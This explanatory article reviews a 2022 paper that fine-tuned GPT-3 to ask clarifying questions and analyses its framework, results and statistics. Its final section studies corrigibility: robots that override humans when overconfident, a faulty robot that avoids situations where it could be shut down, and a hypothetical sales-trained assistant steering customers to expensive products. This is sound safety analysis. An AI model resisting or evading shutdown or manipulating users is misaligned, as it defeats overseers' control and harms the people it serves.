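# Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and Krueger's "Assistance with large language models" (2022): training a model to ask what the user means

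## The assistance framework and the authors' path from gridworlds to language models

*Assistance with large language models* is a short 2022 paper by Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, Egor Krasheninnikov and David Krueger of the University of Cambridge. It is about how an AI system should handle questions with several plausible readings. People often ask such questions, and a system that replies at once has to guess which reading they meant. The authors took GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, and fine-tuned it (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) to answer clear questions directly and to ask what the user meant when a question was vague. The resulting model answered vague questions somewhat more accurately than a version that could not ask.

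The authors presented the paper at a workshop at NeurIPS, a large annual machine-learning conference, but records differ on which one. The paper's first page lists the Second Workshop on Interactive Learning for NLP (natural language processing), while the online catalogue ML Anthology lists the ML Safety workshop. It may have appeared at both.

The experiment is small, and much of its interest comes from the theory behind it. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and Krueger presented it as a way to bring the assistance framework, an idea from research on aligning AI with what people want, to language models. They wrote that researchers had previously demonstrated assistance only in toy gridworlds, small boards of squares on which a simulated robot moves.

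### Reward learning and assistance

The assistance framework comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent (a robot or a program) acts in an environment step by step and receives a numerical reward for how things are going. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has seen, and training searches for the policy that collects the most reward over time. Somebody has to specify the reward, which is easy to get wrong. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeat a textbook example in which designers reward a vacuum robot for the act of cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up again.

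Reward learning replaces the handwritten specification with data. Designers first use people's feedback or behaviour, such as demonstrations of a task or choices between two outcomes, to fit a model of what people want. They then optimise for those modelled preferences in a separate step. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a retrospective on the forum LessWrong, describes a very ambitious version that people in the field used to discuss, in which designers would infer human values from a record of behaviour as large as the internet and then train an AI to maximise those inferred values.

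Assistance merges the two steps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define it as a game between a human, H, and a robot, R. The game has a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, a rule that gives the probability of the next state once both have acted, and a set Θ of possible reward parameters. Each θ in Θ fixes a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which assigns a number to each combination of state s, human action a_H and robot action a_R. At the start, a state and a value of θ are drawn at random. Only the human sees θ, but the robot knows how probable each value was before the draw. At each step, both players observe the state, act, see what the other did and receive the same reward.

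Because the robot's reward depends on a θ that it cannot see, it has a reason to learn about θ without a separate incentive. An action that reveals something about θ is worth taking whenever the better choices it allows later outweigh what the robot gives up by taking it. Asking the human a question is one such action, and the robot evaluates it the same way it evaluates moving a square to the left. The authors called this a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game. "Assistance game" is the later name, according to a progress report by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI, 2020). The definition has lasted, and *AssistanceZero* (2025) also describes a two-player game with a shared reward function that the assistant is initially uncertain about.

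An example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows why it matters that the human is a player too. A human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human moves first and can make two items in any mix. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A human with θ = 0.52 likes paperclips very slightly more and, acting as if no robot existed, makes two of them, worth 1.04. A robot that began with every θ equally likely, and that assumes the human is acting alone, concludes that θ is above one half and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human instead makes one of each and the robot reads this as near indifference, the human's items are worth only 1, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.04 on the first move and gains 3.2 on the second. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that ordinary expert behaviour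 is generally a poor way to teach a robot what one wants.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that every assistance game reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) with one decision-maker. A Markov decision process is a model of sequential choice in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action. In a POMDP, part of the state is hidden from the agent, which receives observations and keeps a belief, meaning a probability for each state that the world might be in. For an assistance game, the hidden states are the pairs of a world state and a value of θ. The robot can therefore play optimally while remembering only the current state and its belief about θ. The reduction makes the game exponentially easier than the general problem of two cooperating players with private information, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the reduced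 problem may still be very hard to solve.

### Question answering as an assistance problem

In an appendix to the 2022 paper, Krasheninnikov and colleagues say the exact equivalence between their dialogues and assistance is "trivial to show", but do not write it out. The mapping below is reconstructed from the definitions above. Its cost term, κ, has no counterpart in their paper.

- The hidden state is q, the question that the user really means to ask. It stays fixed during the conversation.
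- The observations are the user's words: first the question x as typed, later a reply u if the assistant has asked for one.
- The actions are to give an answer, which ends the conversation, or to ask a clarifying question c.
- The reward is 1 for an answer that is correct for q and 0 for any other, less κ for each clarifying question, since questions take up the user's time.

After reading x, the assistant forms a belief b(q) proportional to P(q) · P(x | q), where P(q) is how common the intended question q is and P(x | q) is how likely someone who means q is to phrase it as x. After asking a clarifying question c and getting a reply u, it multiplies each b(q) by P(u | q, c) and rescales the results to add up to one. Under the best policy, the assistant asks when the expected gain in accuracy exceeds κ.

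The authors' instructions for their human labellers include the question "How old is Harry Potter?" The user might mean the character's age on starting school, his age in the last book's epilogue, the age of the first film or the age of the first book. Suppose that these four readings are equally likely and have different answers, and that the assistant knows the answer to any clear question with probability p. Answering at once then succeeds with probability p/4. If the user's reply would settle the meaning, asking first gives an expected reward of p − κ, where κ is the penalty for asking. The assistant should therefore ask whenever κ is below 3p/4. When a question has only one reading, the assistant should answer at once, because asking would lower the expected reward from p to p − κ.

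The behaviour that the authors trained into GPT-3 thus follows from the mathematics, but the value of asking depends on more than whether a question is vague. If nine users in ten mean the same thing by a question, asking can add at most p/10, so a good assistant will often just answer. The gain also scales with p, so an assistant that knows few of the answers gets little from asking, however vague the question.

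The mapping also simplifies by treating the user's choice of words as a fixed fact about the environment, described by P(x | q). In the paperclip game, the human chooses actions partly to teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this the main difference between their model and a 2014 model by Fern and others, in which the human is part of the environment. The question-answering formulation above follows the 2014 model.

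### Learning from a room, then from a conversation

Dmitrii Krasheninnikov came to the subject through robots. As a master's student in Amsterdam, Krasheninnikov wrote on a personal home page that the work focused on how an AI can robustly infer what humans want from what they do. Krasheninnikov worked with CHAI, at the University of California, Berkeley, during and after the degree. There Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, examined the state in which people have left a room for evidence of what they want.

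In their main gridworld, a person, Alice, asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention that it should not break the vase in the way. A robot that took the instruction literally would walk through the vase. But Alice has been moving about in this room for some time and the vase is still whole, which suggests that she avoids it. Suppose, for illustration, that someone who didn't care about the vase would have walked through it on half of all trips, and that a careful person never would. After one trip, an intact vase is twice as probable if Alice is careful, and after five trips it is 32 times as probable. The robot can learn little from the room's carpets, because a carpet looks the same whether or not Alice minds walking on it. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, a blog post about the research, explained that such an inference would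 be useful for household chores because they are meant to change a house, but most possible changes are undesirable.

The algorithm applies this reasoning to every possible past at once. It scores a state s by a weighted sum of features, θ · f(s), where one feature might count broken vases. It assumes that Alice chooses almost at random between actions that are about equally good, and almost always picks the best action when it is much better than the others. For a candidate θ, it adds up the probabilities of all the paths Alice could have taken to the state s₀ that the robot observes, which gives p(s₀ | θ). It then adjusts θ to maximize that probability. To choose the robot's actions, the authors added the inferred reward to the reward Alice had stated, with a weight λ that balances the two.

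Shah and colleagues tried this in five small environments. In one, the robot avoided breaking the vase. In another, with a stated reward of zero, it saw apples in a basket and went on harvesting. In a third, one of two batteries was missing and a toy train was still running, from which the algorithm inferred that Alice wanted the train to run. The robot picked up the remaining battery and left its place at the door to deliver it to the train, even when its instructions mentioned only the door. Two rival methods, which penalised changes to the room, failed that version of the test. The new algorithm failed when the vase stood far from any route that Alice would sensibly have taken. An intact vase was then no evidence that she had taken care to avoid it, and the robot broke it. The robot did better here when it did not know where Alice had started, because it then had to consider routes that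 would have put the vase at risk.

The authors acknowledged that their assumptions were unrealistic. The robot knew exactly how its world worked, and people had chosen the features by hand. A follow-up, *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), replaced the hand-picked features with learned ones. In the terms used above, the method is reward learning: the robot infers what Alice wants, then plans, without ever speaking to her. But near the end of the paper, Shah and colleagues suggested that when the inferred wishes conflict with the stated ones, the robot should perhaps point this out to Alice and ask her.

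Asking questions is central to *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), which Rohin Shah wrote with Krasheninnikov and eight others. Shah explained its argument on TalkRL, a podcast about reinforcement learning, with the example of a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice. She is at the office, where the robot can't reach her, and may want apple, blueberry or cherry. The crust is the same for all three, so a robot that learns and acts under a single policy can plan to make the crust, wait until she is home, ask about the filling and then finish the pie. A reward-learning system, in which one module infers what Alice wants and another acts on the result, cannot form this plan because the module that acts cannot ask questions.

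Shah argued that the same separation leads to pointless questions. A household robot that must first learn the whole reward function might sensibly ask when its owner likes to have dinner, but it might then ask what colour to paint the house and where the owner would hide if Martians landed. All three questions bear on what the owner wants, but only a system that also predicts its own actions can tell that the last will probably never matter. Another advantage Shah gave is that an assistive robot can fetch the mixing bowl as soon as it sees a person gathering ingredients for a pie, while a reward learner would have to watch one whole session and help in the next.

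The case for assistance is strongest where the robot has to act before it can ask. Reward learning has narrowed the gap in asking relevant questions. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) presents a method that picks questions for their value in finding a good policy, instead of trying to learn the reward equally well everywhere. It significantly outperformed earlier methods in simulated driving and movement tasks. The two frameworks also overlap, since the 2020 paper by Shah and his co-authors showed that reward learning is equivalent to a special case of assistance in which all the communication happens before any of the acting.

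### From solving the game to imitating a good player

"Assistance with large language models" (2022) moves from gridworlds to language and trains the model by imitation instead of solving the POMDP. Earlier researchers had built assistive agents with exact POMDP solvers or deep reinforcement learning, in worlds small enough for those methods to work. A conversation has far too many possible questions, replies and answers to enumerate, and nobody can write down P(x | q) for English.

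Krasheninnikov and colleagues avoided the problem by using behavioural cloning, which trains a model to reproduce what people did in recorded examples, with no reward signal. Given pairs of a conversation so far, h, and the assistant's next turn, a, training adjusts the policy π to make the sum of log π(a | h) over all the pairs as large as possible. That sum does not include the belief b(q) or the cost κ. If the model learns to ask at the right moments, this is because the people who wrote the examples had the assistant ask at those moments. The authors concluded from this that the same procedure could teach a model any interaction protocol, their term for a pattern of exchange between an AI and a person, whether or not the pattern is optimal for some assistance game.

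On TalkRL, Shah distinguished how people train a system from what the system then does, and noted that training on human feedback can produce a system that behaves as the assistance framework describes. The 2022 model counts as assistance by that standard, because the user knows something that the model does not, the model can find it out by asking, and a single policy decides whether to ask or to answer. But the framework's guarantees, including the argument that an agent uncertain about people's wishes has less reason to resist correction, apply to agents that act optimally in the formal model, and they don't extend to a cloned policy. The 2022 task is also much simpler than the pie example. The model asks at most one question and has nothing useful to do while it waits for the answer, so the task doesn't show the advantage that most clearly separates assistance from reward learning.

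Imitation is also no longer the only way to take assistance games beyond gridworlds. *AssistanceZero* presents an assistance game in Minecraft, the block-building video game, with more than 10^400 possible goals. Its assistant uses a neural network to predict the human's actions and rewards, and uses those predictions to plan ahead. It outperformed imitation learning in that game and significantly reduced the number of actions that human participants needed to finish a building. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a version in which human and assistant interact repeatedly. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and Krueger had neither result in 2022. The Minecraft comparison suggests that imitation gives up some performance where planning is feasible, although placing blocks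 is very different from open conversation.

Dmitrii Krasheninnikov's later papers are mostly about how language models learn and what they represent internally. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, again written with Egor Krasheninnikov and Krueger, among others, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024. Two workshop papers followed in 2025. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* is about probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and *Language models' activations linearly encode training-order recency* reports that this activity contains a signal of how recently the model was trained on a piece of information. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov's home page, as archived in January 2026, includes these three papers and the 2019 paper on the state of a room among six selected publications, but not the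 2020 paper on assistance or the 2022 paper.

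## Training GPT-3 to answer or ask, and measuring whether it helped

To clone the behaviour of a helpful assistant, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and Krueger needed examples of it, which they built from an existing collection of ambiguous questions. Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) made that collection, *AmbigQA*, by taking 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google and paying annotators to search Wikipedia for every plausible answer. When a question had several answers, the annotators rewrote it once for each, changing as little as possible. For example, a question about when the first Harry Potter film came out became one about its London premiere (4 November 2001) and another about its cinema release (16 November). More than half of the questions reserved for testing had more than one answer.

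Krasheninnikov and colleagues call such an original question vague and its rewrites clear. AmbigQA's training set gave them 4,749 vague questions and 14,082 clear ones, about three per vague question. The dataset contained no conversations, because Min and colleagues wanted a system to give people all the answers at once rather than ask a clarifying question.

### Writing the conversations

The labellers' instructions describe two characters, Alice and her assistant Bob. Alice has a precise question in mind but asks a vague version of it. The labeller sees the vague question and the clear questions Alice might have meant, then writes a clarifying question for Bob to ask and, for each possible meaning, a reply from Alice.

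In the Harry Potter example, Bob asks whether Alice is interested in the character, the actor, the book or the movie. The labeller then writes Alice's reply for each of the four meanings, such as "The character when he starts school." The final answers were already in AmbigQA, so the labellers only had to write the two middle turns. They did this for 611 vague questions, producing a four-turn conversation for each of the 1,771 intended meanings. The resulting dataset is called ClarifyingQA.

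The labellers had an advantage over the model because they could see the possible meanings when they wrote Bob's question. The model sees only the vague question and has to work out what the user might mean. The example also relies on Alice's cooperation, since Bob's question does not distinguish between Harry's age at school and his age in the epilogue, but she supplies that detail anyway.

### One model with two ways to begin

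The authors fine-tuned the largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, for four passes through a training set with three parts:

- 12,311 direct answers, in which the model sees a clear question and learns to produce its answer
- 611 clarifying questions, in which the model sees a vague question and learns to produce the labeller's clarifying question
- 1,771 answers after clarification, in which the model sees the vague question, the clarifying question and the reply, and learns to produce the answer.

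The input has the same format in the first two parts, so only the wording of the question indicates whether it is vague. A direct answer begins with "A:" and a clarifying question with "Clarifying Q:", so the model selects one or the other when it writes its first words. Some earlier systems used a separate model built to detect vague questions. Here, one model detects the vagueness, writes the clarifying question and gives the final answer, without first writing out any reasoning about what the user might want.

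As a baseline, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and Krueger fine-tuned a second copy of GPT-3 on all 14,082 clear questions and their answers. Its input always ended in "A:", so it could not ask anything. The comparison is fair because both models learned from the same answers. The assistance model saw 1,771 of them at the end of a conversation and the other 12,311 without one. Training the baseline on vague and clear questions together worked noticeably worse.

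Vague questions may have been easier to spot because every clear question in the training set was an annotator's rewrite of a vague one. The set left out ordinary searches with a single meaning, which make up about half of AmbigQA's training questions. Rewrites tend to be longer than the original searches, and often have tidier grammar and capital letters, so the model may have learned partly to tell edited questions from unedited ones.

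### Exact match and the simulated user

Both models had to answer without consulting any documents. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and Krueger scored them by exact match, the share of questions for which the model's answer is identical to an accepted one. They followed the procedure in Lee, Chang and Toutanova's *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (2019), removing trivial differences such as capital letters before comparing the answer with every accepted version. They ignored answers longer than about four words.

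Exact match marks many correct answers as wrong. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) give the example of a question about a former name of Beijing, where "Jicheng" is correct but doesn't count because the list of accepted answers has only "Peking". When people rechecked 301 answers from InstructGPT, a descendant of GPT-3, its score rose from 12.6% to 71.4%, largely because exact match had rejected its long answers. Ten question-answering systems that looked up their answers in Wikipedia gained 13 to 22 percentage points. The scores in the 2022 experiment are therefore probably too low. The comparison between the two models should be less affected, since both learned to give the same kind of short answer.

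The right answer to a vague question depends on what the user meant, so Krasheninnikov et al. picked one of the corresponding clear questions at random and treated it as the intended meaning. The baseline had to guess this meaning, but the assistance model could ask a clarifying question, and another copy of GPT-3 replied in place of a person. They had fine-tuned this simulated user on the labellers' replies in ClarifyingQA. Its input contained the vague question, the intended clear question and the assistant's clarifying question.

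Because the simulated user knows the intended question, its reply can make the meaning clear even if the assistant's question was poor. A conversation in which the authors played the user illustrates this. They asked who invented computers, and the model asked whether they meant the first mechanical computer, the first electronic computer, the transistor or the computer programming language. They replied that they meant the first digital computer, which was not among the options, and the model answered John V. Atanasoff. Exact match would count this as a success for asking, because it measures whether an extra exchange leads to more correct answers. It is a poor measure of whether the clarifying question was good.

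### The results

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and Krueger tested the models on AmbigQA's development set, which they had not used for training. It contains 1,172 vague questions and 4,856 corresponding clear ones. They also forced the assistance model to answer or ask by adding "A:" or "Clarifying Q:" to the end of its input, and trained another version on a more balanced mix of examples.

| Model | Vague questions | Clear questions | Entire development set |
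|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, unable to ask | 0.140 | 0.244 | 0.186 |
| Assistance model, free to choose | 0.161 | 0.242 | 0.203 |
| Same model, made to answer at once | 0.134 | 0.244 | 0.184 |
| Same model, made to ask first | 0.166 | 0.205 | 0.191 |
| Second assistance model, balanced training data | 0.131 | 0.167 | 0.150 |

The option to ask raised exact match on vague questions from 0.140 to 0.161, which is about 25 more correct answers out of 1,172. The baseline scored 0.104 lower on vague questions than on clear ones, and the gain closed a fifth of that gap. The two models did equally well on clear questions.

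No single weighting of the other two columns gives the last column, and the paper does not explain it. The numbers would fit if the last column covers all 2,002 original questions in the development set, about 830 of which have only one meaning. The assistance model would then have done at least as well as the baseline on ordinary searches with one meaning, which would ease the worry about edited questions.

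The baseline did better on vague questions than it would have by guessing the meaning at random. A model that knows 24.4% of the answers and picks at random between two equally likely meanings should score 0.122, and less on the many vague questions with more than two. The baseline may have tended to guess meanings whose answers it knew. Another likely reason is that different rewrites of a question can share an answer. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, found several such cases in AmbigQA. For a question about who made the song "Total Eclipse of the Heart", the answer to four of the rewrites is the songwriter Jim Steinman, so asking which of those four the user meant could not improve the answer.

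### How certain the gain is

The gain might have been larger, smaller or absent with a different sample of questions. Krasheninnikov et al. estimated this uncertainty with a bootstrap. They drew 10,000 new sets of questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats within each, and scored the models on every new set. The standard deviation of the scores was close to 0.01 for every model, and from this they derived confidence intervals of about 0.0002.

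Those intervals are too narrow by a factor of 100. The standard deviation of the bootstrap scores already estimates the sampling error, so two standard deviations come to 0.02. The textbook formula, given in Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), confirms this. The standard error of a score s on n questions is √(s(1 − s)/n), which is 0.0101 for a score of 0.140 on 1,172 questions. The figure of 0.0002 comes from dividing 0.01 by the square root of 10,000, the number of resamples, and then doubling the result. It measures how precisely the average of the bootstrap scores was calculated, so running more resamples would shrink it even if the model answered no new questions.

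The paper does not test whether the difference between the two models is statistically significant, so the figures here are calculated from its published scores. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is √(0.01² + 0.01²), or about 0.014. The gain of 0.021 is then about 1.5 standard errors, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.007 to 0.049. Because this interval includes zero, the gain is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

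Both models answered the same questions, though, so their scores are not really independent. If the models tend to do badly on the same questions, some of the noise cancels out when the scores are subtracted. Miller's formula for paired comparisons subtracts 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂ under the square root, where SE₁ and SE₂ are the two standard errors and r is the correlation between the models' results on individual questions. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the standard error to 0.01 and put the gain at about two standard errors, roughly the conventional threshold for statistical significance. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that the paired error on many benchmarks is about as large as one model's own standard error, which would give the same result. However, Wang did not study AmbigQA, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues did not report the correlation.

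The two forced conditions give better evidence that asking helps. The same fine-tuned model scored 0.134 on vague questions when it had to answer directly and 0.166 when it had to ask first. The difference, about 37 correct answers, is a little over two standard errors even without pairing. It also cannot come from differences between training runs, whereas the gap between the fine-tuned model and the baseline could. The experiment gives fairly good evidence that a clarifying exchange improves this model's answers to vague questions, and weaker evidence that the complete system, which decides when to ask, beats the baseline.

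### Why the model missed so many vague questions

After a clarifying exchange, the assistance model should have almost as much information about a vague question as about a clear one, but it scored 0.081 lower on vague questions. "Assistance with large language models" suggests two reasons: there was very little conversation data, and the simulated user may have given poor replies.

To investigate the first, they measured how well the model told the two kinds of question apart. It asked for clarification on only 1.2% of clear questions but failed to ask on 44.6% of vague ones. (The paper calls these the false discovery rate and the false omission rate. Those names normally refer to shares of the questions a system asked about or answered directly, but the paper describes them as shares of clear and vague questions.) Even so, the trained model asked about vague questions far more often than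 chat models usually do. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that ten later models with no special training to ask did so on at most about 5% of AmbigQA's ambiguous questions.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and Krueger blamed the mix of training examples. In the examples that show the model only a question, direct answers outnumber clarifying questions by 20 to 1. If the model learns those proportions and chooses the likelier opening, it will ask only when the wording is at least 20 times as typical of a vague question as of a clear one. Behavioural cloning includes no explicit penalty for asking, so the mix of examples in effect sets one. The ratio came from how many conversations the researchers had labelled, and is unrelated to how often people ask vague questions or how much they mind being asked what they mean.

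Krasheninnikov et al. trained another model with only 611 direct answers, as many as there were clarifying questions. It failed to ask about only 7.1% of vague questions, but it asked about 12.2% of clear ones. Its accuracy also fell, to 0.131 on vague questions and 0.167 on clear ones. This drop may be due to the smaller training set rather than to asking more often, because removing 11,700 of the 12,311 direct answers also removed most of the model's training in how to answer. They could have changed the balance without removing answers by repeating the clarifying questions in the training data, or by having the original model ask at a lower probability of "Clarifying Q:". The paper reports neither experiment. Krasheninnikov et al. call the need to choose a balance a significant limitation, since they would not necessarily know the best one in real applications.

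Some of the misses may not be mistakes. Min and colleagues observed that ambiguity is often apparent only after someone has researched the question, and a model without access to Wikipedia may not have learned that a film had a premiere before its general release. AmbigQA also labels some questions as ambiguous even though, as worded, they have only one answer. Tang and colleagues rejected, for example, a question about the latest version of the iPhone's software. Its supposed alternative meanings are different questions, about the version released in 2017, 2016 or June 2014.

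Failing to ask about some vague questions seems to have lowered the model's score only slightly. When the model could either ask or answer, it asked about roughly 650 vague questions and scored 0.027 higher than when it had to answer everything directly, a gain of about 32 correct answers. Forcing it to ask about the other 520 or so raised the score by only another 0.005, or about six answers. Chance could matter with differences this small, but they suggest that the model tended to ask where asking was useful. The failures to ask also account for very little of the gap between vague and clear questions. Even when the model always asked, it scored only 0.166 on vague questions, against 0.242 on clear ones.

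Most of the gap must therefore come from the exchange itself. The assistant may have asked unhelpful questions, the simulated user may have given unhelpful replies, or the assistant may have made poor use of good replies. The results on clear questions also point to the exchange. Forcing the model to ask lowered its score on these questions from 0.242 to 0.205, a drop about half the size of the gap that remained on vague questions, even though a clarifying question should only waste a little time when the user has already said what they mean.

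Krasheninnikov and colleagues took this drop as further evidence that the simulated user was poor, while noting that it had only learned to clarify vague questions. The assistant's training data also contained no conversations that began with a clear question, so the assistant may have caused part of the drop. Later research supports caution about simulated users. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept the same AI agent on a set of retail customer-service tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. Those conversations are longer and more complicated than a single reply about what a question means, but the 8.9-point range is about four times the gain that Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured. They suggested evaluating the assistant with real people, which would show how much of the shortfall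 was due to the simulated user.

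## Whether imitating a helpful person keeps the safety benefits of assistance

Krasheninnikov and colleagues hoped that clarifying questions would make AI safer as well as more accurate. In an appendix, they filled in an "X-risk sheet", a questionnaire that Hendrycks and Mazeika published in 2022 to help researchers analyse how their work bears on existential risk from AI. The authors describe a future in which AI systems can do anything a person can do in front of a computer, and billions of copies run most of the economy. If those systems had the wrong goals and resisted correction, people might lose most of their control over the course of civilisation. The authors' argument that their research could help has three premises:

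1. An agent that is uncertain about what its user wants has less incentive to resist correction.
2. Such an agent is also less likely to knowingly pursue goals that the user does not want.
3. Training language models to find out what users want, when a task requires it, produces agents of this kind.

If all three hold, this training should make a model safer at any given level of ability. Krasheninnikov et al. take the first two from earlier work, which they say applies to assistive agents "in theory". The third rests on the similarity between their dialogues and an assistance game.

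### Why an uncertain agent would accept correction

An agent is corrigible if it has no incentive to resist people's attempts to correct it or shut it down. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, lists four requirements from a 2015 paper by Soares and others. CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games. The agent should have an incentive to shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, and no incentive to prevent people from pressing it, to press it itself, or to create other agents that disobey shutdown commands.

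An agent that maximises a fixed reward tends to fail the second requirement. It can't achieve its objective once it is off, so it has a reason to disable the switch even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues showed how uncertainty can remove that reason. In their game, a robot doesn't know how much an action it is considering is worth to the human. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human either allow it or switch the robot off. Switching off is worth 0.

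Suppose the action is worth 10 to the human if it is good and −10 if it is bad, and the robot estimates a 60% chance that it is good. Acting immediately has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the human always makes the right choice, waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the human will block the action whenever it is bad. The robot chooses the option with the highest expected value for the human, so it waits and does not disable the switch.

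The advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more confident, and it can disappear if the human makes mistakes. The table gives the expected values at two levels of confidence, for a human who is always right and for one who is right nine times in ten.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a human who is always right | Wait for a human who is right 90% of the time |
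|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

With these payoffs, a robot that leans towards acting will wait only if it is less confident in the action than in the human's judgement. A robot that is 99% confident in the action will override a human who is right 90% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence, and give the example that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a later reworking of the model, also notes that a robot has less incentive to defer if it is too certain of what people want and knows they are irrational.

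Waiting, like asking how old Harry Potter is, is valuable because the human's response is evidence of what the human wants. If people pressed the switch at random, the robot would learn nothing from it, and waiting would never be better than the best of its other options. The robot's incentive to accept correction therefore depends on its beliefs about the person correcting it, as well as on its uncertainty about the action.

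### What happens when the designers make a mistake

The designers have to supply those beliefs, or a way of forming them, and they may get them wrong. Suppose the robot is rightly 80% confident in an action, but assumes the human is right 70% of the time when the true figure is 99%. It calculates that waiting is worth 5 and acting is worth 6, so it acts, although waiting would really have been worth 7.9. A bad prior (the robot's beliefs before it sees any evidence) can do more lasting damage. If the prior gives zero probability to the action being harmful, no protest from the human can change that belief.

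Carey worked through a related case, in which the error is in the reward function. The human's preferences depend on a parameter θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The robot can choose a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The robot doesn't know θ, but the human does and can advise it. In one case in ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, so the robot calculates that the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so the robot prefers the risky action whatever the human tells it, even though it is still uncertain about θ.

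Adding a shutdown command does not help, because the faulty robot expects shutting down to be worth 0 and carrying on to be worth at least 2. In 5% of cases, the robot has the sign error and θ = 1, and these cases lower the expected value of the game by 2.5. The other 95% add at most 1.45, so the human would do better not to use the robot.

Carey then considered a robot hard-coded to obey the shutdown command. The human can recommend the safe action and shut the robot down if it does anything else, which raises the expected value to 0.9. But this works only if the robot cannot avoid situations in which the command is available. If it can, the faulty robot avoids them because it expects to lose reward if shut down.

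Checking the robot's predictions of human behaviour would catch some errors. In a 2017 proposal by Milli and others, the robot obeys for a fixed number of steps, and keeps obeying indefinitely if it has predicted the human's choices badly. Carey's counterexample is a robot that records a good action and a bad one as the same action. It predicts the human perfectly, passes the test and then chooses the bad action every time. Carey concluded that a shutdown mechanism should be a small module that engineers can verify and that works even when much of the rest of the system is wrong.

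How much these examples count against assistance depends on how easily realistic errors lead to disaster. Rohin Shah, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov's co-author on *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, wrote on the AI safety website Alignment Forum that nobody knows how to specify the possible rewards and the model of human behaviour correctly. Shah thought that assistance might therefore have narrow safety margins. But because there is so much evidence that people don't want to be murdered, Shah was not sure that a slightly wrong model would lead a robot to conclude that murder is acceptable. Carey's sign error is more severe than a slightly wrong model, because it makes the evidence irrelevant to the robot's choice.

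### What imitation avoids

Krasheninnikov and colleagues cite Carey's point that assistive agents trained by reinforcement learning need a correct prior over what users want and a correct model of how users behave. They say their method "sidesteps these issues". A cloned model copies human assistants, so those assistants decide how to find out what users want and how to satisfy them.

This reply is partly right. Nobody had to specify a probability for each possible meaning of "How old is Harry Potter?", or a formula for how people phrase their questions. The labellers used their ordinary understanding of English, which is better than any available formula. There was also no reward function, so nobody could have made a sign error in one.

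But the designers still specify the model's behavior indirectly when they choose which assistants it imitates, which situations the examples cover and in what proportions the examples appear. In the 2022 experiment, the mix of examples acted as a hidden penalty for asking. A badly chosen mix may be harder to notice than a wrong penalty in an assistance game, because no single number in the system represents it.

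Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and Krueger also concede that human assistants may not act in users' best interests and that the model would pick up their biases. On the X-risk sheet, they ticked the box for approaches that depend strongly on handcrafted features, expert supervision or human reliability. Suppose a company trained a shopping assistant on conversations with salespeople who earned commission. The model might learn to ask excellent questions about what customers wanted, then use the replies to recommend the most expensive product they would accept. The risk was small with ClarifyingQA, whose labellers had nothing to gain from a question about Harry Potter, but it would grow with the value of the advice.

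### Asking without being uncertain

Avoiding a specification doesn't by itself preserve the safety argument for assistance. In the off-switch game, the robot accepts correction because it represents its uncertainty about what the human wants, treats the human's choice as evidence about that, and compares the expected value of its options. Behavioural cloning trains a model to predict what an assistant would write next, which does not require the model to do any of those things.

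A model could learn to produce the same clarifying questions in two very different ways. It might consider the possible meanings of a question, estimate their probabilities and ask when the answer depends on which is right. Or it might learn that people ask for clarification after short questions with certain kinds of wording. If both methods matched the labellers' examples equally well, training would not favour the first. Even the probability that the model assigns to asking is an estimate of how likely the labeller was to ask, not a measure of the model's uncertainty about the user. It changes with the mix of training examples even when the question and its possible meanings stay the same.

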